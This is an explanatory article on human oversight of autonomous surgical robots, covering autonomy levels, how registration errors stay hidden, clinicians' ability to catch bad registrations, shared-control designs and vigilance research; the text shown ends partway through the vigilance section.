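# Human oversight of autonomous surgical systems: monitoring, handover and accountability

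## What autonomous surgical systems do today

An autonomous surgical system carries out part of an operation without a surgeon's hand guiding each movement. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1991 and a robot called PROBOT, which removed prostate tissue. Robots now on the market mill bone for joint replacements, cut away prostate tissue with a jet of water and harvest hair follicles for transplants. A clinician approves what each robot will do and then watches it work. Human oversight of these systems covers that clinician's work, the rules about who must be present, and who is accountable and who pays when a patient is harmed.

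### A robotic knee replacement

In a total knee replacement, the surgeon replaces the worn surfaces of the thigh bone (femur) and shin bone (tibia) with an artificial joint. Much of the work comes before the first incision. In Health Data Management's *Zimmer Biomet wants what happens after knee surgery to shape the next* (2026), Jonathan Vigdorchik, an orthopaedic surgeon and senior executive at the implant maker Zimmer Biomet, describes how he prepares. He checks the patient's record, studies the X-rays, measures angles, sizes the implant and enters the results into the robot, copying some of the figures from a sheet of paper.

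The surgeon opens the knee and performs registration, which aligns the robot's map of the patient with the actual bones. An optical tracking system then follows the femur, the tibia and the robot's tool. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the six standard cuts that come next, one across the top of the tibia and five that give the end of the femur flat faces to fit the inside of the implant.

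Most commercial knee robots guide the saw or hold it to a planned path while the surgeon supervises continuously, according to Lu and colleagues. A few do more. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these, Think Surgical's TSolution One, whose software designs a plan around the patient's anatomy. Once the surgeon has accepted the plan, the robot mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

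The surgeon then takes over again, tests how the ligaments hold the joint, fixes the implant and closes the wound. This part is hard to plan. Vigdorchik told his audience that the condition of the muscles and ligaments, and how soft tissue feels during the operation, can force changes to a careful plan.

Other people work throughout the operation. An anaesthetist keeps the patient asleep or numb and monitors the vital signs. A scrub nurse or technician passes instruments, a circulating nurse works outside the sterile area, and an assistant often holds the leg and keeps tissue out of the way. Only the bone cutting is autonomous, and people do the rest of the procedure by hand.

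### Teleoperation and supervised autonomy

The milling step is an example of supervised autonomy, in which the robot performs a step itself while a clinician watches and can stop it or take over. Most of what hospitals call robotic surgery, however, is teleoperation, where a surgeon moves the robot's instruments from a console and the robot makes no decisions about the operation. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, the best-known surgical robot, works this way.

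A robot's appearance is a poor guide to whether it or a surgeon is operating. The title of ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) credits the robots, although the report adds that surgeons guided them. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California San Diego team that ran the operations, describes how a senior surgeon sat at a console, wore a headset that showed the view from a camera inside the animal, and moved a hand controller. Software turned each hand movement into a scaled movement of the humanoid's wrist, which moved the keyhole instrument fixed to it. The instrument followed the hand with a delay of about 156 milliseconds, slightly more than the 150 that earlier studies treat as desirable.

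A keyhole instrument has to pivot about the point where it passes through the abdominal wall. The software estimated that point on its own from camera images and smoothed the estimate as the pig breathed and the robot's base drifted. This did not involve choosing what to cut. When the drift grew too large, the team paused and recalibrated. The first gallbladder removal took 56 minutes of active control and eight deployments of the robot; the second took 32 minutes and four deployments. During the second, the team used suction and cautery to control minor bile spillage and bleeding from the liver bed. Both times, the surgeons clipped the duct and the artery by conventional keyhole technique because no clip applier fitted the robot.

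Liang and colleagues report that a veterinarian gave and monitored the anaesthetic, staff of the simulation centre prepared and draped the animal, and surgeons and trainees placed the ports. One surgeon worked at the console while another clinician stood at the bedside to manage the camera, hold tissue back and adjust instruments. Engineers helped to position the robot. A second humanoid briefly took over the camera and retraction during the first operation. ABC News reported that two humanoids completed the second operation, but the paper does not support this. The surgeon at the console had to control every movement continuously, as at any other surgical console.

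### The levels of autonomy

Engineers and surgeons grade surgical robots by autonomy, from machines that only follow the surgeon's movements to machines that operate with no human involved. Lee and colleagues used a five-level scale (other versions add a level 0) to classify the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023. The table shows how many robots they counted at each level and what the human must do at that level.

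| Level | What the robot does | What the human must do | Robots in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists under the surgeon's control | Control the instruments continuously | 42 (86%) |
| 2 | Runs a preprogrammed action for one task | Choose the action, start it and watch it | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Produces a plan fitted to the patient and carries it out | Review the plan, accept or change it, then watch | 3 (6%) |
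| 4 | Makes decisions during the procedure | Supervise those decisions and intervene | 0 |
| 5 | Performs the procedure alone | Nothing while it runs | 0 |

For these figures, Lee and colleagues searched two FDA clearance databases and a device registry, screened 37,981 records, reviewed 6,445 reports in full and identified 49 distinct robots. The three at level 3 were a prostate biopsy robot, a hair transplant robot and TSolution One. Nineteen of the 49 came with clinical test data, including all three at level 3. The FDA filings for two robots listed machine-learning features, which helped with registration, camera control and measurement but did no cutting.

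The review describes the market at the end of 2023 well, but it has some limits. One researcher did the screening. The review counts models, so a teleoperated robot found in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one that is rarely used. A single level can also cover very different machines. Level 2 includes both Senhance, a robot for keyhole surgery with features such as automated camera control, and AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the surgeon has completed a treatment map. A lapse of attention would matter far more with AquaBeam. Lee and colleagues accept that their levels do not measure risk, which depends on the procedure.

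By their count, seven of the 49 robots do not fit the FDA's own description. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because it holds that every robot it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control.

### Level 3 or level 4?

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate some machines much higher. They place bone-milling robots at level 4, along with the lasers that correct eyesight. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence. In their account, stereotactic radiosurgery follows the same pattern, with a machine delivering a preplanned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. They describe the pacemaker as level 5 "in all but name" because it senses and acts for years with no clinician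 watching.

Lee and colleagues found nothing above level 3. Differences in scope explain some of this, because their review of electromechanical surgical robots excludes devices such as pacemakers. But both papers cover bone milling and describe the same procedure, in which the surgeon approves a plan and registers the anatomy, and the robot then removes the bone under supervision. They disagree about what the level should measure. Gumbs and colleagues consider whether the machine or the surgeon's hand alters the tissue. Lee and colleagues also consider where the plan came from, and they reserve level 3 for robots whose software generates a plan for the individual patient. By that standard, laser eye surgery would probably rank at level 2, because the surgeon sets the parameters.

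The higher number has some merit because it draws attention to how little the surgeon does while the tool is cutting, and a cut is permanent even if a human planned it. But Gumbs and colleagues themselves call this autonomy "programmed rather than learned", and that difference matters more to a supervisor than whether the surgeon or the robot is holding the tool.

When a robot executes a fixed plan, the surgeon can review the whole path on a screen before the first cut, without time pressure, and reject it. During the operation, the surgeon then watches for departures from the plan, such as a bone that has shifted, a registration that has slipped or a tool that is off its line. A robot that chooses each movement from sensor data has no complete plan to review beforehand. The clinician has to judge each choice during the operation, and needs to know the procedure well enough to recognise a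 bad choice even when the robot executes it perfectly.

Gumbs and colleagues argue that medicine has already accepted autonomous devices, which is true of programmed devices. But if "level 4" covers both an eye laser and a future robot that selects its own cuts, a hospital could wrongly take the laser's long record as evidence that the same supervision will be enough for the robot. The review's scale has a milder form of this problem because its level 3 combines making a plan with carrying it out. A more useful description would state separately who makes the plan, when a human approves it, and whether the machine can change it afterwards.

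### Monogram's knee robot

Monogram Technologies, which Zimmer Biomet has since bought, developed a knee robot called mBôs for the operation described above. Zimmer Biomet (2025) reported that the semi-autonomous version received FDA clearance in March 2025 and that a clinical study of the fully autonomous version began that July. The review's search ended in December 2023, so its count includes neither version.

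The first patient had surgery at the Krishna Shalby Hospital in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reported that the company described the operation as the first fully autonomous saw-based knee replacement on a patient. "Saw-based" matters because milling robots had been preparing bone by themselves for years. The trial is designed to assess safety and effectiveness in 102 knee replacements at several Indian sites, with three months of follow-up.

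In *Rise of surgical robotics*, on its European website, Zimmer Biomet uses "fully autonomous" to describe robots that perform "defined surgical steps independently under surgeon supervision", which is supervised autonomy. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, the company used a different phrase, "surgeon-guided, autonomous". Neither description implies a robot at level 4 or 5.

In those first-quarter results, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced that the Indian study had finished enrolling patients, but gave no clinical outcomes. The only assessment of the first operation came from Monogram's founder and chief medical officer, Douglas Unis, who called it "flawless". An interested party's opinion of a single case is weak evidence. Neither announcement included how often the surgeon had to stop or correct the robot, which would be the most useful number for judging oversight.

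Even if none of 102 patients suffered a particular complication, its true rate could be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Three months of follow-up can reveal early problems but is too short to show how well an implant lasts. Surgeons may also watch a new robot more closely in a first trial than they will once it is familiar.

Zimmer Biomet's chief executive told investors in November 2025 that the company planned to launch the fully autonomous version in late 2027 or early 2028, MedTech Dive reported. ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet transformation off to strong start in 2026* gives the same dates and puts the semi-autonomous launch in early 2027. In November 2026 the company presented a broader idea, "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", which would link planning, surgery and recovery. One of its executives summed up the promise as "transfer the burden, never the judgment".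 Health Data Management judged this to be a design goal and said the presentation did not show any single system that can do all three today.

Some researchers want the robot to do more than follow the plan. For their ArthroCut system, Lu and colleagues took a general model trained on images and text and trained it further on recordings from 21 knee replacements. The model uses scans, live camera images and tracking data to produce a sequence of commands to move, align or cut. Rules block nonsensical commands, such as a cut before a valid alignment. In seven bench trials on a knee prosthesis, the system's average success rate was 86% over the six cuts. Success meant staying within a set distance of the planned surfaces, so a human plan still defined the target, and the model generated the commands to reach it. The failure rate of about one in seven is far higher than a surgeon could accept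 in a patient.

### Soft tissue

Bone suits robots because it is rigid. A plan made from a scan is still accurate when cutting begins, provided the scan is correctly aligned with the patient. Soft tissue moves when an instrument touches it and changes shape with every cut, so the robot has to keep updating its plan. Kilmer and colleagues describe autonomous soft-tissue surgery as largely confined to academic research.

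The landmark system is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR. According to Lu and colleagues, it sutured living tissue under supervision more consistently than human surgeons did. In later work, a robot joined sections of small bowel in pigs through keyhole incisions and recovered from disturbances to the task. More recent research has turned to gallbladder removal, particularly clipping and cutting. SRT-H, a 2025 system tested on excised pig tissue, uses two layers of learned software. The upper layer selects the next step and expresses it as an instruction in words, and the lower layer turns the instruction into movement. A human observer can read the instruction to see which step the robot is about to attempt. However, excised tissue does not bleed or move with breathing, so results on it are weak evidence of how often a supervisor would need to step in during a real operation. Kilmer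 and colleagues also describe a trade-off between learned methods, which adapt better to new situations, and methods built on explicit models, which put predictability and safety first.

Their own kidney system, from 2026, combines the two. It performs partial nephrectomy, the removal of a tumour together with a thin shell of healthy tissue. A depth camera captures the visible surface, and a neural network trained in simulation for that particular kidney infers the full anatomy underneath, including the hidden parts of the tumour. The system then draws up a dissection plan, which a human checks. One robotic arm cuts with an electrosurgical tool while the other holds the tissue with a vacuum gripper. The cycle repeats with a new image, a new plan and another human check.

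The team tested the robot on eight hydrogel kidneys modelled on patients' scans. It made 77 cuts and removed all eight tumours without cutting into one. It aimed for a 6 mm margin and missed that figure by 1.6 mm on average. Eight cases are too few to show that the robot is safer than a surgeon. Kilmer and colleagues cite a rate of 5.5% for operations on real patients that leave tumour at the edge of the specimen, and a surgeon with that rate would complete eight operations without a failure about 64% of the time. The bench test also began with the kidney exposed and unobstructed, and it left out clamping the blood vessels and repairing the organ afterwards.

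The worst error in this operation, cutting into the tumour, is often invisible to the supervising clinician. A misplaced suture or clip can be seen at once, but the surgeon may learn of a cut into the tumour only from the pathologist, hours or days later, when cancer cells may already have spread. Kilmer and colleagues therefore have a person check each new plan before the cutting. That person sees the network's estimate of where the tumour lies but has no direct view of the tumour to compare it with. In the team's tests, the estimated centre of the tumour was off by about 2 mm on average.

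## Supervision: what the clinician can check and change

The person who checks the kidney robot's dissection plan can catch an absurd plan, but will probably miss a plausible one based on a wrong estimate of the tumour's location. Checking a plan is only one form of oversight. Each form depends on certain conditions, and if one is missing, the clinician may still carry out the oversight but it won't protect the patient.

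### Approving, watching, correcting and stopping

Surgeons use pedicle screws to steady the spine in a fusion operation. Each screw passes through a pedicle, a narrow bridge of bone beside the spinal canal. When a robot drills the hole for the screw, the supervising clinician can approve the planned path, watch the drill follow it, correct the path or stop the drill.

| Act | Information | Skill | Authority | Time |
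|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | The scan, the planned path and evidence that the robot has located the vertebra | Planning this operation | Power to reject the plan or require a new registration | Enough to inspect the plan before drilling |
| Watch the execution | The drill's real position in the bone | Recognising an early departure from the plan | Freedom to refuse other duties | Unbroken attention while the drill turns |
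| Correct it | What has gone wrong, and in which direction | Choosing a better path, and perhaps drilling it by hand | Permission to change the plan, and controls that accept the change | Enough to work out the change, usually with the drill paused |
| Stop it | A sign of trouble, without a diagnosis | Judging when a halt is safer than going on | Permission to halt without asking anyone | Less than the drill needs to reach a nerve |

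Approval fails most easily when the surgeon lacks information. A surgeon who accepts a screw path on the scan, with no evidence that the robot has located the vertebra, has checked only half of what determines where the drill will go. Watching is more likely to fail for lack of time. A surgeon in the room who is answering questions about the next patient is not watching, and even an undistracted observer becomes less attentive as the minutes pass.

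Correction takes the most skill, because the clinician has to know what would be better as well as what is wrong. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, expect that staff who may not hold traditional clinical titles will increasingly verify a robot's software. Such a person might recognise a misplaced path but be unable to choose a new one. Even a skilled surgeon cannot correct the path if the software offers only "continue" and "abort".

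Of the ways a clinician can intervene, stopping the system requires the least knowledge and the most speed. If a clinician takes two seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, a drill advancing at 1 mm per second goes 2 mm deeper, and one advancing at 10 mm per second goes 20 mm deeper. A technician who must first ask the surgeon for permission takes longer. Stopping the drill, however quickly, does not repair the hole it has already made.

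RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter for specialists in medical-device regulation, classifies machines by how far a human can control them. Under direct control, the machine performs a task and then waits for the user to act. Under supervisory control, it senses, decides and acts by itself while the user can intervene. The chapter calls a device autonomous if the user cannot intervene in time, regardless of what controls it has. One robot can combine these arrangements. For example, a knee robot is under direct control when it waits for the surgeon to approve its plan, and under supervisory control when it mills the bone. Having a person in the room therefore does not establish "meaningful human control", the ethicists' term for influence that is more than nominal.

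### How a registration error hides

The surgeon plans a screw path on a three-dimensional CT scan of the spine, but the patient lies in a different position during the operation, so the robot has to locate the vertebra again. This step is called registration, and its accuracy is one of the hardest things to confirm in bone surgery.

One method uses X-rays taken during the operation. Software calculates what an X-ray of the scanned bone would look like from a given position, compares it with the real X-ray, and moves and rotates the virtual bone until the two match. The result is six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Engineers call this 2D/3D registration because it fits a three-dimensional scan to flat images.

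A registration error can be invisible on the robot's screen. Registration is the rule, *T*, that converts positions on the scan into positions in the operating room. If the surgeon plans to put the drill tip at position *p* on the scan, the robot moves it to *T(p)*. To draw the drill on the scan, the software applies the inverse rule, *T*⁻¹, and displays the tip at *T*⁻¹(*T(p)*), which is *p*. The drill therefore appears exactly where the surgeon planned it, whether or not *T* is correct. If the correct registration is *R*, the drill's true position on the scan is *R*⁻¹(*T(p)*), but the software can't display that position because nobody knows *R* during surgery.

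Even if the plan is excellent and the robot follows it perfectly, a screw can go in the wrong place if the registration is wrong. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that current robots typically carry out plans without independently verifying the registration. A registration error therefore misplaces the instrument or implant unless the system or a person detects it.

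The size of the error can also vary with location. A 2-degree rotation error in registration displaces a point 10 mm from the centre of rotation by about 0.3 mm, and a point 50 mm away by about 1.7 mm. A surgeon who checks one landmark near the centre may find nothing wrong. Depth is harder still to judge from a single X-ray, because moving a bone along the beam barely changes its outline.

A surgeon can detect the error using information from outside the loop. When the bone is exposed, the surgeon can touch a known landmark with a tracked probe and check whether the screen shows the tip there. In keyhole spine surgery, skin and muscle cover most of the bone, so the surgeon relies more on images. An X-ray from another angle can help if someone compares it properly.

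As early as 2000, Guéziec, Wu and colleagues were working on ways to show clinicians how accurate the registration was in robot-assisted hip replacement (*Providing visual information to validate 2-D to 3-D registration*). Automatic checks have not removed the need for a person. The 2026 review by Cho and colleagues cites a 2015 method by Varnavas and colleagues that relied on restrictive assumptions and still failed in more than 6% of cases. Hospitals also can't simply look up how a product scores, because regulators have no standard metrics for registration performance, according to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES.

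### Can people spot a bad registration?

In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery* (2023), Sue Min Cho, Grupp and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked 22 participants to judge simulated registrations on 12 X-ray images of the pelvis. The experiment compared three displays. A neutral display showed only the outline of the computed X-ray on top of the real one. An "attention-guiding" display added circles around regions that might not match, and a "correspondence-suggesting" display added arrows from the outline to features that might fit better.

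With all three displays, participants distinguished larger errors from smaller ones better than chance. The best accuracy was 65.1%, with the arrows, when the team used one threshold for an acceptable registration across all the displays, and 70.4%, with the circles, when each display had its own threshold. Because the most accurate display depended on how the threshold was set, the experiment does not establish which one a manufacturer should adopt. Even with the extra marks on the image, a large share of the judgements were wrong.

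Cho, Taylor and Unberath, in *Misjudging the Machine*, tracked where people looked during what appears to have been the same experiment. All 22 participants had some background in medical imaging or image processing. Those who looked more often and for longer at the mismatched regions made smaller errors. However, the eye tracker failed for 12 people, so this result is based on ten. It also doesn't show whether looking longer improves judgement or whether people who are good at the task know where to look. Participants could not zoom or pan, which a surgeon might expect to do.

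People may not try hard enough when they do the task in an office. *Feeling the Stakes*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, tested this by moving the task into a mock operating room. All 21 university volunteers trained in an office on six X-rays of single vertebrae. Some then judged six more in the office, while the others judged six more beside a robot arm and a draped model of a patient. Whenever someone in the second group accepted a registration, the arm moved as if to insert a needle. The team excluded three volunteers whose answers about their surroundings did not match the room they had been in, which left nine in each group.

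The people beside the robot clicked through the images about twice as often as those in the office (11.0 clicks against 5.5) and reported being more careful. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 70% in the office, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With nine people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the results don't suggest that higher stakes would make a poor check dependable. The two groups felt about equally responsible for the outcome.

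Accuracy alone does not show how often people accept a bad registration. Cho and colleagues report that participants in the mock operating room correctly judged 70% of "positive" cases (sensitivity) and 77% of "negative" cases (specificity), but do not state whether a positive is a good registration or a bad one. Participants accepted 30% of the bad registrations if "positive" means bad, and 23% if it means good.

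If 50 out of 1,000 registrations in a hospital were bad, checkers with those error rates would accept 12 to 15 of the bad ones and reject roughly 220 to 285 good ones. Most rejections would therefore be false alarms, and each would keep the patient under anaesthetic for longer. After enough false alarms, a team could easily learn to proceed despite its doubts.

Software can give the clinician a second check on the registration. The model that Cho and colleagues built in 2025 compares the real X-ray with the computed one and recommends accepting or rejecting the registration. They trained and tested it on pelvic images from five cadavers, and counted a registration as good if the landmarks were on average less than 2 mm from their true positions. Alone, the model was right 76% of the time. Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged 12 cases in each condition. Weighted to match the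 mix of cases in the full test set, their accuracy was 55% unaided and 71% with the model's recommendation. When they also saw an explanation, consisting of a heat map of influential regions and the model's estimated certainty, their accuracy was 68%.

The rise in accuracy from 55% to 71% is less impressive than it looks, because about 72% of the registrations in that test set were bad, and a person who rejected every one would have scored 72%. The model accepted about a quarter of the bad registrations, and of all the registrations it accepted, about 45% were bad. Participants did well when the model was right, but even with the explanations they often failed to overrule it when it was wrong, which is when a human check is supposed to help.

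The revised version of the paper, *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), again found that the model alone was the most accurate. Its abstract also reports that people working with the model had better sensitivity and specificity than "standalone approaches". If they had beaten the model alone on both measures over the same cases, they would also have been more accurate, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Either the comparison mixes different sets of cases, or the improvement is over unaided people. Participants reported a significantly lower workload with the model's help, which would be good news if they were checking just as carefully, but they might have been checking less.

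None of these experiments tested experienced surgeons as a group, and surgeons might do better. They also have other evidence, such as the feel of the bone and further X-rays. But the experimental task closely resembles approving a registration on a screen, and a hospital should not rely on a surgeon's approval as a safeguard until someone has measured how well surgeons do this. The required accuracy depends on the operation. Cho and colleagues cite tolerances in spine surgery from 3.8 mm down to 0.0 mm, so a registration that passes their 2 mm test could still be unsafe for a particular screw.

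### Displays of uncertainty and previews of motion

Most proposed aids are meant to give the supervisor better information. A robot could display the uncertainty in its registration instead of one crisp outline. The 2026 review by Cho and colleagues describes work by Geshvadi and colleagues (2025) that maps how confidence in the registration varies across the surgical field during simulated brain tumour removal. A map suits the problem better than a single score because a registration can be accurate at one point and wrong a few centimetres away. Frisken and colleagues (2021) combined uncertainty about the outlines of structures with the predicted shift of the brain, and marked the resulting volumes as risky when planning a path.

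An uncertainty display helps only if it shows high uncertainty when the registration is wrong. Software can find a false match that fits the image well and assign it low uncertainty. The Johns Hopkins group has measured how some uncertainty scores relate to actual accuracy, but the review describes using those scores to guide operators only as a possibility. Researchers still need to show that surgeons with such a display reject more bad registrations without rejecting many more good ones.

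Previews let the clinician see a movement before the robot makes it. A "digital twin", a detailed virtual copy of the robot and the patient's anatomy, could simulate a cut on screen and reveal a collision or an awkward approach. Cho and colleagues describe this as promising but cite no trial in which a preview helped surgeons catch errors. Previews would mainly strengthen approval. They would do little to reveal a bad registration, because a simulation built on the same registration would show the tool in the right place relative to the plan even though it would be in the wrong place relative to the patient.

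### Augmented reality

Augmented reality (AR) draws computer images over the clinician's view of the real world. It can show a planned path on the patient, so the surgeon does not have to look away at a monitor. It has helped users align virtual objects with real ones when both are three-dimensional. In their review, Cho and colleagues cite Fotouhi and colleagues (2020), whose reflected views made this alignment more precise, but they consider the harder task of checking a scan against flat X-rays largely unsolved.

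Some AR systems also let the clinician act on what they see. According to the review, Vörös and colleagues (2022) built an interface for robotic pedicle screw placement that shows the planned path. A surgeon who sees a problem can adjust the path during the operation or control the robot directly.

Some of the evidence on which display to choose comes from people drilling by hand. *How different augmented reality visualizations for drilling affect trajectory deviation* compared AR displays used by expert surgeons and novices to drill pilot holes for pedicle screws. Most holes were within 2 degrees of the planned angle, and the two groups performed similarly. Participants liked a display of rings at the edge of their view because they could keep their eyes on the drilling, and only the rings scored significantly better than standard navigation for ease of use and mental load. A target cross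 produced smaller deviations, and it showed the angle continuously, whereas the rings had a blind spot within the 2-degree target.

The display that users preferred was not the most accurate, so a manufacturer choosing by satisfaction survey would have picked a less accurate one. The study also concerns people who control the drill themselves. They get immediate feedback from each hand movement, while a supervisor has to notice someone else's mistake, so good results in guiding a drill may not carry over to supervision.

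### Sharing control

Other designs change who controls the tool from moment to moment. In confidence-based shared control, the software scores how reliable its own measurements or actions are likely to be. The higher the score, the more control shifts from the human to the robot. The robot can also pause and request help, which raises the separate problem of handing over control.

Cho and colleagues cite two examples from soft-tissue surgery. Saeidi and colleagues (2018) tested a scheme of this kind on STAR, the suturing robot, and found that it reduced the operator's working time compared with manual control while maintaining safety. Kam and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to closing the vaginal cuff, the top of the vagina after removal of the womb. These experiments suggest that a robot can direct a person's effort to the difficult parts of a task. However, if the robot makes a mistake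 with high confidence, it keeps control when the human should have it.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, use the surgeon's attention in place of the machine's confidence. The surgeon wears an AR headset that shows an enlarged model of the vertebra, the planned path and the drill. The surgeon's hand holds a device that transmits the forces of drilling. The headset also tracks the eyes and calculates *a*, the fraction of the last two seconds that the surgeon spent looking at relevant objects such as the drill or the vertebra. The robot's share of control, *w*, follows from it:

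- If *a* is below 0.1, *w* = 0 and the surgeon has to push the drill forward.
- If *a* is between 0.1 and 0.9, *w* = (*a* − 0.1) / 0.8.
- If *a* is above 0.9, *w* = 1 and the robot drills at 1 mm per second.

The robot keeps the drill on its planned line throughout. Unusually, it does less when the surgeon looks away, whereas a driver-assistance system might take over from a distracted driver. This makes sense for drilling because a stationary drill is usually safer than a moving one that nobody is watching.

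Chen and colleagues asked three participants to drill 30 mm into synthetic bone and interrupted them with 20 seconds of mental arithmetic. At its set speed, a fully automatic drill could advance 20 mm in that time, two-thirds of the target depth. Under shared control, the drill moved less during the distraction than under full robot or full human control, and participants exerted the least effort over the whole task.

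With only three participants, the study is a demonstration. Its safety measure counted any movement during the distraction as unsafe, and the scheme withdraws the robot's push when the user looks away. A good score therefore mostly confirms that the mechanism works, and does not show whether the holes were drilled in safer places. A surgeon can also look at the drill without checking its position. If the registration were wrong, the surgeon could watch a drill that appeared to be inside its planned path, and the robot would still provide full control.

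### Does oversight shrink as robots do more?

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a six-level version of the autonomy scale. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, identify that paper as the source of the worry that human oversight will decrease as autonomy rises. They respond that oversight increases as the surgeon actively performs less of the operation. Support staff also remain essential for tasks such as positioning the patient and placing the instrument ports.

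Part of the disagreement is over what "oversight" means. It can mean the time a clinician spends supervising rather than operating, which increases almost by definition when a robot takes over the cutting. A surgeon at a teleoperation console spends little time supervising because the surgeon is doing the work. Oversight can also mean the ability to change what happens to the patient, which can decrease even as supervision time increases. For example, a surgeon who watches a fast robot all day may affect the result less than one who holds the saw for ten minutes.

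Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also argue from safety. They think oversight is unlikely to decrease if highly automated surgery is to be safe, because surgical robots can lose power, move unexpectedly or drop parts of instruments into the patient. These risks are a good reason to want more oversight but a weaker reason to expect it, since a hospital under pressure to cut costs might provide less. They also warn that such machines can cause harm that humans cannot necessarily "anticipate, control, or rectify", and where that is true, another observer would not help.

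Their starting point is also doubtful, because they put most of today's surgical robots at level 3, whereas Lee and colleagues placed the great majority of the models they reviewed at level 1. With most robots in use, clinicians have hardly begun to shift from performing surgery to overseeing it.

Considering the four acts separately gives a more exact answer than either general claim. When a robot takes over a fixed, preplanned cut, approving and watching matter more because the surgeon's hands no longer correct small errors. When a robot chooses its own movements, supervision depends less on approval and more on watching and correcting, which can demand more than a person can do.

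### Tasks too fast to interrupt

The RAPS chapter gives the example of a machine-learning robot for eye surgery and suggests that keeping the human out of the immediate control loop may be safer. A person who intervenes may not know the device's exact state and may decide too slowly or wrongly, so the intervention could cause harm. The chapter recommends continuous oversight combined with periodic reviews of how the device performed for individual patients and for groups of patients.

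On a task like this, oversight does shrink during the seconds in which the robot acts. The clinician cannot correct a movement that finishes before a person can respond, and a stop button may prevent only the next movement. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues could still be right about the total amount of oversight, but only if the hospital and manufacturer add work before and after the act to replace what the clinician can no longer do during it.

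A clinician who cannot review every movement of an adaptive robot can still approve boundaries before it starts, such as a region it may not enter or a depth it may not exceed. Software can enforce these boundaries faster than any person could. But they also depend on registration, as Cho and colleagues point out, and a misplaced boundary can protect the wrong tissue. Confirming the registration by an independent method before the robot starts is therefore a better use of time than closely watching a movement nobody can interrupt.

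Reviewing an operation afterwards comes too late to prevent harm to that patient, though it may allow early treatment. It mainly benefits later patients, and small numbers of operations limit what it can detect. If a software update doubled the rate of a complication from 1% to 2%, a hospital that reviewed 100 operations would expect two cases instead of one, and could not distinguish the increase from chance. Reviewers would need to pool data from many hospitals. They would also need each operation's plan, registration, tool movements and images to tell whether an injury came from a bad plan or from a good plan carried out in the wrong place.

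## Vigilance: watching a machine that is usually right

A surgeon supervising a bone-milling robot may go many minutes without having to correct anything. To stop the robot in time, the surgeon has to notice one bad movement after hundreds of good ones. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, mostly outside hospitals, and distinguish three kinds of failure.

People detect fewer rare events the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. A surgeon who would have noticed the tool drifting in the fifth minute might miss the same drift in the fortieth. Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. It grows with the machine's record of success, so a surgeon could be complacent in the first minute of the two-hundredth operation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other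 evidence contradicts it. For example, a surgeon might accept a registration because the software recommends it, even though the X-ray outlines visibly don't match.

All three can lead to the same injury, but they need different remedies. A rest break might help a tired watcher detect problems again, but it gives a complacent one no new reason to doubt the robot.

### Mackworth's clock test

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the founding experiment in vigilance research in 1948. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. It reports that detection fell reliably after the first half hour, for both visual and auditory targets. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced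 or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

The speed of the decline depends on the task, so half an hour is not a safe limit. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a test in which people watch a stream of images. Most images stay on the screen for 800 milliseconds, and people must respond only to the few that stay for 1,120. Detection drops within three minutes. Neither test closely resembles watching a robot cut bone, so a hospital cannot use either to set a maximum shift length for supervising surgeons.

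### Seeing a fault and reporting it

A count of missed faults does not show why people missed them. Suppose a robot's drill begins to vibrate slightly. The vibration might be harmless, or the bit might be slipping, and the surgeon has to decide whether to stop. Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, separates two parts of that decision. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a person can tell a fault from normal running. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the person requires before reporting a fault.

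Researchers calculate both from two proportions. Hits are the share of real faults that the person reports, and false alarms are the share of normal moments that the person wrongly reports as faults:

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −[*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.64 for 5%. The table applies the formulas to a hypothetical surgeon at the start and end of a long watch.

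| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 70% |
| False alarms | 5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.93 | 2.58 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.18 | 0.76 |

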